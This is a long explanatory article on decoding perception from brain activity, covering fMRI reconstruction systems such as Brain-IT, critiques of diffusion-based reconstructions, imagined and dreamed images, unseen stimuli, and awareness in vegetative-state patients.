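Many neurons in V1 respond best to lines at one particular angle. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed that fMRI can pick up which orientation a person is viewing. Researchers had assumed it was too coarse for this, because neurons that prefer different angles share a voxel. As *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* explains, some voxels responded very slightly more to one orientation than to another. By adding up these weak preferences across V1, the decoder could work out, on individual trials, which of eight orientations a volunteer was looking at. Kamitani and Tong assumed that the preferences arose because V1 groups neurons that prefer similar angles into narrow columns, which voxels sample unevenly. Others have since questioned that explanation, but the decoder works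 whether or not it is right.

They then laid two gratings over each other at right angles and asked the volunteers to attend to one of them. The display was the same whichever grating they attended to, but the pattern of activity shifted strongly towards the attended orientation. The decoder was therefore picking up something about the person as well as the screen. But the volunteers could see both gratings throughout, and the change was in their attention. The attended grating may also have looked different, for example bolder, but the decoder's output could not show that.

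An orientation decoder can only output answers that were in its training set. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, avoided this limit by starting with forward inference. They scanned two people for 70 runs over five days, according to Gallant Lab's *Natural Images fMRI Data (vim-1)*. HealthDay reported that the two were Kay and Naselaris. They looked at 1,750 photographs of subjects such as animals, buildings and food. From these scans the team built a small model of every voxel, describing the part of the visual field it covered and the orientations and sizes of detail it responded to most strongly.

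Such a model can predict a voxel's response to a photograph that nobody has seen in the scanner. To identify a new photograph, the team scanned the volunteer looking at it, used the models to predict the response to every photograph on a list, and picked the one whose predicted pattern was closest to the measured pattern. With 120 photographs on the list, this was right 92 percent of the time for one volunteer and 72 percent for the other, compared with less than 1 percent for guessing. Models that included only each voxel's place in the visual field did much worse, so the method used more than the rough layout of the picture.

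Kay and colleagues' method only identified which photograph in a list a person had seen, but they suggested that it might soon be possible to reconstruct a picture of a person's visual experience.

### Reconstruction and Brain-IT

Unlike identification, reconstruction does not need a list that contains the right answer. In 2008 Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues showed volunteers 400 random patterns on a grid of ten by ten squares, and trained separate decoders for small patches of the grid. The grid allows 2^100 patterns, so the training set covered almost none of them. The combined decoders could still reproduce new patterns, including crosses and letters, because every pattern is a combination of the same patches and early visual cortex is laid out like a map of the visual field.

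Most current systems for reconstructing photographs from brain activity work in two stages, which Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, call translation and generation. The translator turns brain activity into features, the lists of numbers that an artificial neural network uses to represent a picture. The generator turns the features into a picture. In 2023 two teams began using diffusion models as generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by features, until a realistic picture is left. Both teams used features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which produces similar features for pictures with similar subjects.

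Brain-IT, from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, is a current example. Its developers presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, and Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* told readers in November that it recreates pictures with "eerie accuracy". Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-IT*, describe these steps:

1. The system sorts the voxels of all the volunteers into 128 clusters, so that voxels with similar responses share a cluster even if they sit in different places in different brains. Each person contributes about 40,000 voxels, mostly from visual cortex.
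2. For each voxel, it learns a list of 512 numbers that captures what the voxel responds to. It multiplies the list by the voxel's activity and merges the results within each cluster into one summary.
3. A neural network combines the 128 summaries and predicts two sets of features. CLIP features describe what is in each part of the picture. Features from VGG, an older image-recognition network, describe edges, colours and layout.
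4. Another program adjusts an image until its VGG features match the predicted ones. This gives a coarse, blurry layout.
5. A diffusion model starts from a noisy version of that layout and fills in the picture, guided by the CLIP features. A last pass through a second diffusion model makes the result look better.

The scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a scanner with a very strong magnet. Each person saw about 9,000 pictures of their own and 1,000 that all eight shared. Brain-IT trains on the unshared pictures and is tested on the shared ones. Beliy and colleagues also added about 120,000 photographs that nobody had looked at in a scanner, using a separate model to predict the brain activity. The scores are averages over four of the eight people, the same four that earlier teams had used.

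| System and scanning time for each person | Pixel correlation | CLIP two-way score |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-IT, 40 hours | 0.386 | 96.4% |
| MindEye2, 40 hours | 0.322 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT, 1 hour | 0.331 | 93.0% |
| MindEye2, 1 hour | 0.195 | 79.2% |

Pixel correlation measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original pixel by pixel. A correlation of 0.386 means that the reconstruction accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in the original's pixels. The two-way score is the percentage of comparisons in which the reconstruction's features are closer to the original's than to another test picture's. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

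With one hour of scanning from a new person, Brain-IT scores about as well as MindEye2, a leading system from 2024, did with 40 hours. An hour is enough because the rest of Brain-IT has already been trained on other people, and only the lists that describe the new person's voxels remain to be fitted. The dataset has up to 30,000 trials per person over 40 hours, so an hour is about 750 trials. The new person must lie still and look at several hundred pictures while a computer records which one is shown when. The "new" people also came from the same dataset, so Brain-IT has been shown to transfer to another brain, but not to another scanner or a different kind of picture.

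### How much of the picture comes from the generator

Diffusion models make realistic pictures even when they are poorly guided. Beliy and colleagues say this is why earlier reconstructions looked pleasing but often got the position, colour or even the subject wrong. Shirakawa and colleagues, at Kyoto University and the ATR laboratories in Japan, tested how serious the problem was in the two 2023 systems, Takagi and Nishimoto's StableDiffusionReconstruction and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser.

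When plotted, the CLIP text features of the pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset formed about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word, such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". The training and test pictures came from the same clusters, and many test pictures had a close match in the training set, in layout as well as subject. A system could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and having the generator produce a typical example.

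To see whether that was happening, they removed one cluster at a time from the training set. A translator that had never trained on skiing pictures had to translate scans of people looking at skiing pictures. The translated features drifted into other clusters, and the system often identified the right cluster 0 percent of the time. The reason lies in the arithmetic of the usual linear translators. Whatever the new scan, their output is

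predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures and the new scan only sets the weights m. The output is always a blend of training pictures. With varied enough training pictures, a blend can come close to almost anything, and in simulations with more clusters the translator did cope with new ones. With 40 tight clusters, the blends stay near those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

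They also tried both systems on Deeprecon, an older dataset whose makers had deliberately kept the training and test categories apart. The pictures still looked realistic, but they matched the originals much less well. Where the volunteer had looked at a simple geometric shape, the systems produced something realistic that was not that shape. An older method called iCNN, which uses VGG features and adjusts an image to fit them, gave recognisable results on both datasets. (iCNN comes from the same laboratory, so its developers had an interest in the comparison.)

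Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the original. In the most damaging test of this method, Shirakawa and colleagues followed the same procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, so that the data no longer had anything to do with what the person was looking at. They still got convincing pictures. When the pictures cover only a short list of subjects, choosing the best of five attempts by comparing them with the original will often produce something close.

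Ozcelik and VanRullen had not picked images this way, and in a later report they chose three of their five images at random. Other teams have answered the criticism by changing their tests. In tests of MIRAGE, a system for reconstructing imagined pictures, human judges compared each reconstruction with one that the same system made from random brain patterns. Because both pictures look equally realistic, the judges can only prefer the right one if the brain data made a difference.

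Brain-IT probably escapes some of the criticism. It gets its layout from VGG features, which held up better than CLIP features in the Kyoto tests. But the scores in the table all come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and the two-way score is easy to satisfy. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of work on reconstructing imagined pictures, give a formula for what a system would score if it recognised the category and nothing else:

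score = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

Here k is the number of equally common categories and q is how often the system chooses correctly between pictures from different categories. With ten categories and q = 1, the score is 95 percent. With 40, roughly the number of clusters in the dataset, it is almost 99 percent. So a score of 96.4 percent does not show that Brain-IT recovers anything that distinguishes one giraffe picture from another. Its pixel correlation is better evidence that it does, though giraffe pictures also share much of their layout.

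Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct check. Suppose judges pick the right reconstruction 80 percent of the time. The experimenter keeps the target picture but gives the system the scan from a trial with a different kind of picture, and the score falls to 50 percent. With the scan from a different picture of the same kind, it falls only to 78 percent. In this invented case, nearly all the information the system got from the brain was about the picture's category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the measure on independent data, but anyone with a trained system can run it without new scans.

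### Pictures on file and pictures as seen

A system that passed all these tests would still be recovering the stimulus. Suppose a short-sighted volunteer takes off their glasses and looks at thousands of photographs, which all appear blurred. The system is trained to match each scan with the original sharp photograph. Given a new scan, it produces a sharp picture because all its training targets were sharp. It scores well because its output is compared with the original photograph. Neither the training nor the scoring uses the blurred image the volunteer saw.

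For most pictures, the difference between what is shown and what is seen hardly matters, since a person with good eyesight who looks at a photograph of a giraffe sees a giraffe. Researchers rely on this match when they train a decoder on photographs and then apply it to illusions. If a brain area uses the same activity for real and illusory lines, a decoder trained only on real lines should produce a line when a person sees an illusory one, even though no line is on the screen.

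In *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) tried this with seven people. They trained decoders to predict network features from scans of people looking at 3,200 ordinary photographs. They then showed the volunteers two sets of stripes that met at their ends but were offset sideways. People see a faint line along the join, although none is drawn there.

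A program found the strongest line direction in each reconstruction. When the illusory line was at right angles to the real stripes, 61.1 percent of the reconstructions had a strongest direction closer to the illusory line than to the stripes. Random directions would give 50 percent, but the directions clustered around the angles of the stripes and the illusory line, which random ones would not do. When Cheng and colleagues left out the brain activity and gave the generator the stimulus's own features, with noise added to match the decoded ones, this percentage was near zero for all seven people. The illusory line must therefore have come from the brain activity and not from the generator.

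Cheng and colleagues also varied the strength of the illusion. The illusory direction appeared about equally often with 19 and nine stripes, and less often with three, when people see a weaker line or none. It was also more common in the part of the picture where people see the line than where they see only stripes. The match with the reported location was best in the early visual areas V1 to V3. In later areas, the line tended to spread across the whole picture.

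They repeated the test with neon colour spreading, in which the colour of a few red line segments seems to spread into the space between them. In one version, the Ehrenstein figure, the reconstructions showed this spread of red. When thinner black lines broke the illusion, most of the red disappeared from the reconstructions, although the screen had as much red as before. The effect was clear in all seven people. In another version, made of four discs with red wedges cut into them, it was clear in only three of six people. V1 to V3 barely showed the colour in this version, and no single area reconstructed every illusion.

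This is better evidence about experience than any score for photographs, because the reconstruction differed from the image on the screen in the same way as what people saw. But the volunteers described their illusions before the scans, not on each trial, so the experiment cannot show that the line appeared in reconstructions on the trials when a person saw it and not on the others. A brain area might also fill in a line even if the person doesn't see it, just as decoders can detect pictures that people report not seeing. Cheng and colleagues add that their method cannot show that the activity causes the illusion, and Weiskopf makes a similar objection to decoding in general.

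### Imagined pictures

Experimenters can't see what someone imagines, so to check a reconstruction, they usually have volunteers memorise some pictures beforehand and learn a cue for each, such as a letter. The experimenter then shows a letter, asks the volunteer to imagine the matching picture, and scores the reconstruction against the memorised picture.

Suppose the picture shows a leopard facing left, and the volunteer imagines it facing right. A perfect reconstruction of the experience would lose marks, and a generator that drew a standard leopard facing left would gain them. Zhang and colleagues write the problem as an inequality. Let R be the reconstruction, C the cued picture, S what the person imagined, and d the distance between two pictures on some measure:

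|d(R, C) − d(R, S)| ≤ d(C, S)

The experimenter can measure d(R, C) but wants d(R, S). These distances can differ by as much as the imagined picture differs from the cued one, and nobody knows how much that is. Averaging over more trials does not help, because the error is not random but depends on how well a person imagines and remembers the picture. Two-way scores and human ratings don't have even this limit on the error.

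Leila Reddy and colleagues trained decoders to tell apart four kinds of object that people either saw or imagined, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A decoder trained and tested on seeing was right 67 percent of the time, and one trained and tested on imagining was right 50 percent. Decoders trained on one and tested on the other were right 47 and 52 percent of the time, so seeing and imagining an object must share some patterns of activity. But in the early visual areas, only the decoder trained and tested on seeing did better than chance. Using models like those of Kay and colleagues, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues could later identify which of five memorised artworks a person was imagining, even from voxels in the early areas V1 or V2.

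Reconstruction is harder. The main test set is NSD-Imagery, for which the eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset returned to see and imagine six simple shapes and six complex scenes. They also imagined six things that they weren't shown, each prompted by a single word. Zhang and colleagues compiled scores from two reports in which 500 human judges chose which of two reconstructions was the right one.

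| System | Shapes seen | Shapes imagined | Scenes seen | Scenes imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 81% | 74% | 88% | 83% |
| MindEye1 | 79% | 71% | 89% | 82% |
| MindEye2 | 76% | 50% | 91% | 65% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72% | 68% | 88% | 83% |
| iCNN | 76% | 67% | 73% | 70% |

MindEye2 scored highest on scenes that people saw but lowest on scenes that they imagined, and it did no better than guessing on imagined shapes. Simpler systems' scores fell less between seen and imagined pictures. A high score on seen pictures is therefore a poor guide to performance on imagined ones. Brain-IT improves on MindEye2 for seen pictures but may or may not do so for imagined ones.

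The apparently high scores for imagined scenes were obtained under favourable conditions. The volunteers had seen five of the six scenes repeatedly in the original experiment, and the scores come from averages over repeated trials rather than single acts of imagination. MIRAGE also preserved detail less well than the qualities human judges respond to. When volunteers imagined scenes instead of seeing them, it kept 83 percent of its above-chance score in human ratings but only 47 percent of its above-chance pixel correlation.

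Another well-known result comes from a 2024 method by Naoko Koide-Majima, Shinji Nishimoto and Kei Majima, which adds a strong generative model to decoded features. In a test on three people, it picked the right imagined photograph out of two 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent for iCNN. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), a reanalysis of the study, raised a problem of circularity, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Each method's score used its own weighted measure of similarity, the same one it had used to build the image, so the two percentages are a poor comparison. In the original iCNN study, the method could not reconstruct imagined photographs well, though human judges could match its reconstructions of imagined shapes to the right shape 83 percent of the time.

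### Why imagining is not a faint copy of seeing

More scanning can help if imagining produces a weaker version of the brain activity that seeing produces, but it may not help if the pattern is different. The two-voxel colour decoder subtracts voxel B from voxel A and outputs "red" if the result is positive. Seeing red might give +0.4. If imagining red gives +0.1, the result is still positive, and averaging enough trials will bring it out of the noise. But if imagining red comes from signals that travel back from later areas and excite the two voxels differently, it might give −0.1. The decoder would then output "green", and averaging more trials would only make this error more consistent.

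The evidence that Zhang and colleagues review suggests that imagining a picture partly reuses the brain activity involved in seeing it and partly produces different activity. In the later, object-responsive areas, decoders trained on seeing also work on imagining, so a weaker version of the same activity could explain the results. In early visual cortex, they mostly do not work. MEG recordings also show that the activity for an imagined picture emerges later, lasts longer and is less precise than the activity for a seen one. In people who report having no mental imagery (aphantasia), researchers could decode from V1 what the person was trying to imagine, but the patterns did not match those for seeing, which a weaker signal does not easily explain.

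Zhang and colleagues leave the question open but think researchers could test it directly with existing data by comparing seeing and imagining within the same people. The table of scores cannot settle it, because a weak signal could disrupt complicated systems more than simple ones, changing their ranking even if the pattern of brain activity stayed the same.

The result matters most for fine detail. A system like Brain-IT gets its colours and layout from features that describe what the early visual areas respond to, and seeing and imagining seem to differ most in those areas. The subject of an imagined picture comes through much better, and a generator can supply plausible colours and layout for it. A reconstruction of an imagined beach may therefore be right to show a beach, but the position of every palm tree may come from the generator.

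"Imagined" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. In every study in the review that scored a reconstruction against a picture, people were recalling a picture they had already seen. None of the studies did this for pictures that volunteers made up, though it could be done with cues such as "a red triangle above a blue circle", from which a computer can draw the target. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, volunteers saw the picture for four seconds before each attempt to imagine it, so a decoder may be picking up brain activity left over from seeing it.

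### Dreams

Dreamers aren't cued to imagine a memorised picture, so the only label for their brain activity is what they report on waking. In 2013 Tomoyasu Horikawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues let three people fall asleep in a scanner, woke them soon afterwards and asked what they had been seeing. They repeated this until they had about 200 visual reports from each person.

*Reporting dream experience* describes how the team then matched the words for objects and scenes in the sleepers' reports to categories in a dictionary-like database. They found photographs of each category on the internet, showed them to the same people while they were awake, and trained decoders on the resulting scans. Then they ran the decoders on brain activity from the last seconds before each awakening. Given two categories, one of which the sleeper had reported, a decoder chose correctly about 60 percent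 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This design handles the stimulus label problem better than most because the decoders were trained on photographs but tested against the sleeper's reports. Above-chance agreement means that some of the brain activity that accompanies seeing a car while awake also accompanies seeing one in a dream. *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* (Horikawa and Kamitani, 2017) followed this up using network features instead of categories, and found the match more in features for objects and their parts than in those for simple edges.

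An accuracy of 60 percent is very weak evidence of what somebody dreamed. A decoder that is right 60 percent of the time about either member of a pair has a Bayes factor of 1.5, which barely counts as evidence by the convention Poldrack quotes. If a car and a street were equally likely beforehand, an output of "car" raises the probability of a car from 50 percent to 60. The categories also came from the sleepers' own reports, so the decoder was choosing among things that person was known to dream about. And the dreams came from the first minutes of sleep, so the score may not hold for long dreams later in the night.

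People have long hoped to do without dream reports. *Reporting dream experience* quotes dream researchers Calvin Hall and Robert Van de Castle, who speculated in 1966 that instruments might one day show dreams as if on television. The philosopher Antti Revonsuo later imagined a test in which researchers build one model of a dream from brain data alone and another from the dreamer's account, then compare them. If the models agreed, both would gain credibility. If they did not, researchers would have to decide whether the decoder had failed or the dreamer had forgotten. Horikawa's decoders could not settle this, because their categories came from what sleepers said on waking and their 60 percent accuracy was measured against the same reports.

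## When the scan shows something and the person reports nothing

In some experiments, volunteers look at pictures hidden so well that they deny seeing anything, yet a decoder can still extract some information about the pictures from their brain scans. The scans seem to pick up processing without experience. Some patients with severe brain injuries lie silent and motionless but produce brain activity that matches an instruction they have just heard. For these patients, the scan may be the only sign of any experience.

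### Gratings that nobody saw

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, hid a grating from four people by masking it, showing another pattern just before and after it. The grating tilted 45 degrees to the left or right and appeared for 17 milliseconds. A bright ring with lines cut in both directions then covered the same place for 167 milliseconds, and the cycle repeated for 15 seconds. The same grating therefore flashed about 75 times per trial, and one good glimpse would have been enough to answer correctly. After each trial, the volunteers pressed a button for left or right, guessing if they had to. They were right 50.3 percent of the time.

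A decoder trained on V1 activity from some of the trials did better on the rest. Using 100 voxels from a single brain image, it was right about 57 percent of the time and beat chance in all four people. A single voxel was useless. The same method was right about 80 percent of the time in a separate experiment with gratings that people could see.

To compare the two scores, Haynes and Rees assumed that a decoder either detects the orientation or guesses:

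observed accuracy = p + (1 − p) × 0.5

Here p is the share of images in which the decoder detects the orientation. An accuracy of 80 percent gives p = 0.6, and 57 percent gives p = 0.14. Based on the paper's more exact figures, the hidden gratings yielded 28 percent as much as the visible ones in V1, and 5 percent or less in V2 and V3, where decoding was unreliable. The visible and hidden gratings also differed physically, so some of the drop may be unrelated to whether people saw them.

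In this experiment the decoder tracked the stimulus and V1's processing of it, but not the experience. Anyone who took its output to mean "this person sees a grating tilted to the left" would have been wrong on every trial, unless the volunteers had an experience they could not access. Haynes and Rees concluded that orientation signals in V1 are not sufficient for seeing. They left open whether seeing requires the signals to pass some threshold of strength or reach another part of the brain.

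### Unseen animals and objects

Mei, Santana and Soto (2022), in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, looked for representations of unseen pictures beyond early visual cortex. They scanned only seven people, but each completed 1,728 trials over six days. On each trial, a greyscale picture of something animate or inanimate appeared briefly between two bursts of visual noise. The volunteer said which it was, then rated their visual experience as none, a brief glimpse, or clear. A program adjusted how long the picture stayed on the screen so that it would go unseen on many trials.

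Researchers could decode the category of unseen pictures from object-processing areas along the underside of the brain and from parts of the parietal and frontal lobes. Decoders trained on seen pictures also worked on unseen ones. Some of the activity that occurs when a person sees an animal must therefore also occur when an animal is shown and the person reports seeing nothing.

Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, reanalysed the same scans with a harder test. They trained each decoder on one person and tested it on another, for 42 pairings among seven people. The decoders still predicted category above chance from visual, parietal and prefrontal areas, including on unseen trials. The effects were small. Most of the successful areas scored up to about 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

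Mei and Soto also used representational similarity, which measures how alike the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli are. Their 96 pictures made 4,560 pairs. They used an image-recognition network and one person's data to predict another person's brain response to each picture. Pairs with similar predicted responses also tended to have similar measured responses across visual and fronto-parietal areas, though the mapped correlations ranged only from 0 to about 0.03.

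Three of the seven volunteers did better than chance at naming the category on trials they rated as "no experience", so they had probably seen something. When Mei and Soto kept only the four who were at chance, they could still decode the unseen category in visual and parietal cortex, but not in prefrontal cortex. Only the similarity analysis still gave a positive result in the frontal lobe. Mei and Soto point out that four people allow only 12 pairings, so a weak effect is easier to miss.

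The frontal result bears on a well-known theory of consciousness, the global neuronal workspace. According to this theory, a person consciously sees a picture when networks that include frontal and parietal cortex make it available to the rest of the brain, while unconscious processing stays in local areas. Mei and Soto argue that their results count against this theory. They prefer higher-order theories, in which frontal areas represent what sensory areas are already representing.

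Correlations of this size are weak support for that conclusion. Mei and Soto also treated their 42 maps as statistically independent, even though each person took part in 12 of them, so something odd in one person's scans could affect more than a quarter of the maps. The evidence for unseen content is much stronger in visual cortex than in the frontal lobe.

Mei and colleagues found overlap between the brain activity patterns for seen and unseen stimuli, but Huang, Urale and colleagues (2023) found a difference in *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex*. They built squares and diamonds out of eight small elements. Volunteers could see the shapes when their contrast reversed slowly, but saw only a grey screen when it reversed at 120 hertz. In early visual cortex, the activity patterns for visible shapes strongly resembled one another, whatever kind of element made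 up the shape. The patterns for invisible shapes resembled neither one another nor the visible ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that without awareness early visual cortex registers the separate elements but does not group them into a shape.

Both results can be right, because Huang and colleagues looked at early visual areas and simple shapes, while the decoders that were trained on seen pictures and also worked on unseen ones only had to separate two broad categories. But a decoder trained on what people see cannot be relied on to detect everything they are shown but don't see.

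### A decoder that needed clear trials

In *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024) could decode what a picture showed only when people said they had seen it well. They reanalysed fMRI scans of 29 people who were shown a picture of a rooster, fish, watering can or football for 17 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and rated its visibility from 1 to 4. In a region of visual cortex, a decoder told animate from inanimate things 52 percent of the time on high-visibility trials, which was better than chance, and 49.6 percent on low-visibility trials, which was not. MEG recordings from 17 people who had viewed squares and diamonds showed the same pattern.

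"Low visibility" here did not mean unseen, so this result does not necessarily contradict the studies of unseen pictures. In the fMRI data, Barnett and colleagues counted a trial as low if its rating fell below that person's median. Someone who never used the bottom rating could have had trials rated 2 and 3 in the low group. If anything, including them should have made the low group easier to decode. Too little data is a more likely reason for the failure, because the average person had about 27 low trials for each category, compared with more than 60 high ones. Barnett and colleagues had also picked the voxels for how well they predicted the visibility ratings, and these may not have been the best ones for predicting what was in the picture.

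| Study | People | Trials per person, all ratings | What counted as unseen | Decoding on those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and Rees | 4 | 90 | Guesses at the tilt were at chance | 57% in V1 |
| Mei and Soto | 7, of whom 4 were at chance | 1,728 | Rated "no experience" | Above chance in visual and parietal cortex |
| Barnett and colleagues, fMRI | 29 | About 180 | Rated below the person's own median | 49.6% in visual cortex |

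Barnett and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the brain has a signal for how clear an experience is, regardless of what the experience is of. They trained decoders to predict visibility ratings for animate things and tested them on inanimate things, and vice versa. This worked in visual, parietal and frontal cortex. Such a decoder could predict that a person saw something clearly without any information about what it was. The signal might be part of the experience, or it might reflect attention, which also makes things look clearer regardless of what they are. Barnett and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

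### How to show that a picture was unseen

All of these studies depend on the volunteer having really seen nothing, which is hard to establish. Researchers can ask volunteers whether they saw anything, or test them.

Asking runs into the problem that cautious people may deny a faint glimpse. The three people in the Mei study who named the category better than chance on "no experience" trials may have done just this. (They may also have been guessing well without any experience, as some patients with damage to V1 do, a condition known as blindsight.)

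To test whether people are unaware of a stimulus, experimenters make them choose between the alternatives, as Haynes and Rees did, and check that they do no better than chance. With too few trials, this test can miss a faint impression. Suppose a volunteer has one and would be right 57 percent of the time in the long run. In a test with 40 trials, they need 26 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5 percent level, which they will manage about one time in five. Otherwise, the experimenter will record them as unaware and treat whatever the decoder finds as unconscious. With 1,000 trials, the test would almost never miss them.

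In *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual reasoning is wrong even when the tests are longer. Researchers typically show that the brain data differ significantly from chance and people's guesses do not, then conclude that the brain has information the person lacks, without comparing the two directly. Guesses that are right 51 percent of the time and a decoder that is right 52 percent of the time can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

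To make the comparison, Streicher and colleagues put both measures on the same scale, d′ ("d prime"), which is 0 for guessing and rises as two kinds of trial become easier to tell apart. For anyone who favours neither answer,

d′ = 2 × z(proportion correct)

where z gives the proportion's position on a standard bell curve. A decoder that is right 57 percent of the time has a d′ of 0.35. In one study, 43 people tried to tell masked faces from masked houses and had a d′ of 0.02. Streicher and colleagues estimated 0.08 for the brain data, which is the equivalent of being right 51.6 percent of the time. The difference was 0.06, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.14. The original study had counted this as unconscious processing, but the gap could be noise.

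They did the same for 80 experimental conditions from 16 fMRI studies, all of which had claimed to find unconscious processing. The brain data did better than the volunteers' own answers in eight conditions and worse in two. There was no significant difference in the other 70.

Haynes and Rees's study was one of the three that passed. Another, on faces and houses hidden by binocular suppression, had the largest gap in the set, with a d′ of −0.05 for the volunteers and 0.69 for the decoder, which was 63.5 percent correct.

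Some researchers rightly object that this comparison has too little statistical power. Finding no significant difference in 70 conditions does not show that people were aware in any of them. Streicher and colleagues accept that the comparison is often imprecise but reply that this does not justify abandoning a correct test for an incorrect one. The imprecision comes largely from the volunteers' answers, so it can be reduced by collecting more button presses, which costs far less than more scanning.

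A study can pass the comparison and still be unfair to the volunteers. A decoder learns from all the training trials at once, while a person has to settle on a way of guessing as they go along and remember what they saw until they answer. Haynes and Rees avoided some common faults by taking the guesses and the scans from the same trials and testing the same feature in both. However, volunteers had only half a second to respond. The result looks sound, although it comes from four people.

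The four volunteers at chance in the Mei study are a less certain case. Streicher and colleagues excluded claims that rest on people's ratings of their own experience, so their criticism does not directly apply to the "no experience" trials. But they also warn against sorting people into groups after seeing their scores. Someone whose true ability is slightly above chance will sometimes score at chance through bad luck and be placed in the "unaware" group. The decoder will then seem to detect information that the person was unaware of.

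### The patient who imagined tennis

A volunteer who sees nothing can say so, but some people with severe brain injuries give no report at all. They open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but never respond to anyone in a way that suggests awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They diagnose it from behaviour, so a patient who was aware but could not move would receive the same diagnosis.

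In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a woman in this condition. While scanning her, they asked her to relax or to imagine, for 30 seconds at a time, either playing tennis or visiting the rooms of her home. When healthy volunteers imagine playing tennis, activity rises in the supplementary motor area, a part of the frontal lobe involved in preparing movements. When they imagine walking through their home, it rises in places such as the parahippocampal area that responds to scenes. The patient's brain activity resembled theirs in both tasks. Owen and colleagues wrote that this "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware".

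Two published comments said that it did not. In *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Nachev and Husain (2007) described the argument as a reverse inference, without using the term. They wrote that the argument required showing that activity like the patient's cannot occur without the conscious act. They pointed to many studies in which mere exposure to something associated with an action activated brain areas involved in that action, sometimes without awareness.

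Greenberg (2007), in a comment with the same title, suggested that just hearing the last word of each instruction, which named the thing to be imagined (such as "tennis"), might have set off the activity. Greenberg proposed two controls. One was a sentence about tennis that contains no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis". The other was an instruction to imagine visiting the rooms at home after playing tennis. A patient who understood it should show the activity for the house, while a patient who merely reacted to the final word should show the activity for tennis.

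Nachev and Husain proposed comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", which is closer in wording than "relax". This control also has a weakness, because people told not to think of something often think of it anyway.

Owen and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science*. The patient's brain activity had lasted the full 30 seconds, until she was told to rest, whereas words produce a brief response. It had appeared in the areas for imagining movement and places, not in those for processing words. They had also played healthy people a sentence that mentioned tennis but gave no instruction, and it did not produce the sustained activity.

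Nachev and Husain had already argued that the length of the signal proves little because the blood response is so slow. But even a slow response to a single word should end well before half a minute, so Owen's reply is convincing on this point. It doesn't show that the activity could never occur without awareness, but hardly any inference from a scan could meet that standard. It is more useful to ask how often such activity occurs without awareness, and nobody has produced sustained activity of this kind in a person known to be unaware.

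Nachev and Husain also objected to the claim that the patient had made a "decision to cooperate". They noted that if the scan had shown no activity, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, not that she had refused. So the experiment could not have detected a choice.

*Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, a review of such tests, describes a later study that did give patients a choice. Five of 54 patients could change their brain activity on request. The team, led by Martin Monti, asked one of these patients simple questions about his family and life, telling him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer for five of the six questions, and there was too little activity to interpret for the sixth. Five correct answers in a row would happen by chance one time in 32.

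This test is logically stronger than the original because the patient heard the same kind of cue whether the right answer was yes or no. The last word therefore cannot explain why one question produced tennis activity and another produced house activity. To answer correctly, the patient had to understand the question, remember the answer, and remember which kind of imagining stood for it. In *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*, Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2012) later tested a patient who had also followed imagery instructions in the scanner, and found that this person could solve logical problems.

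### How many patients

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported two further doubts that the neurologist Lionel Naccache raised about the 2006 patient. She had relatively few brain lesions, while most vegetative patients have massive damage, so her case might not be a good guide to theirs. He also asked why, if she was conscious, she did not move, given that the pathways for movement seemed intact.

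In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested how common such cases are among 353 adults at six centres in several countries. People with cognitive motor dissociation cannot follow a command with any visible movement but do follow it in the brain. Half of the patients had a physical head injury, and the median time since injury was about eight months. Some had only task-based fMRI, some had only EEG, and about a third had both.

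Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 percent) responded on a scan or EEG. These 60 tended to be younger, to have been injured longer ago, and to have had a head injury. The 2006 patient was therefore far from unique, but the 353 were the people these centres happened to be able to test, so the share among all such patients could be different.

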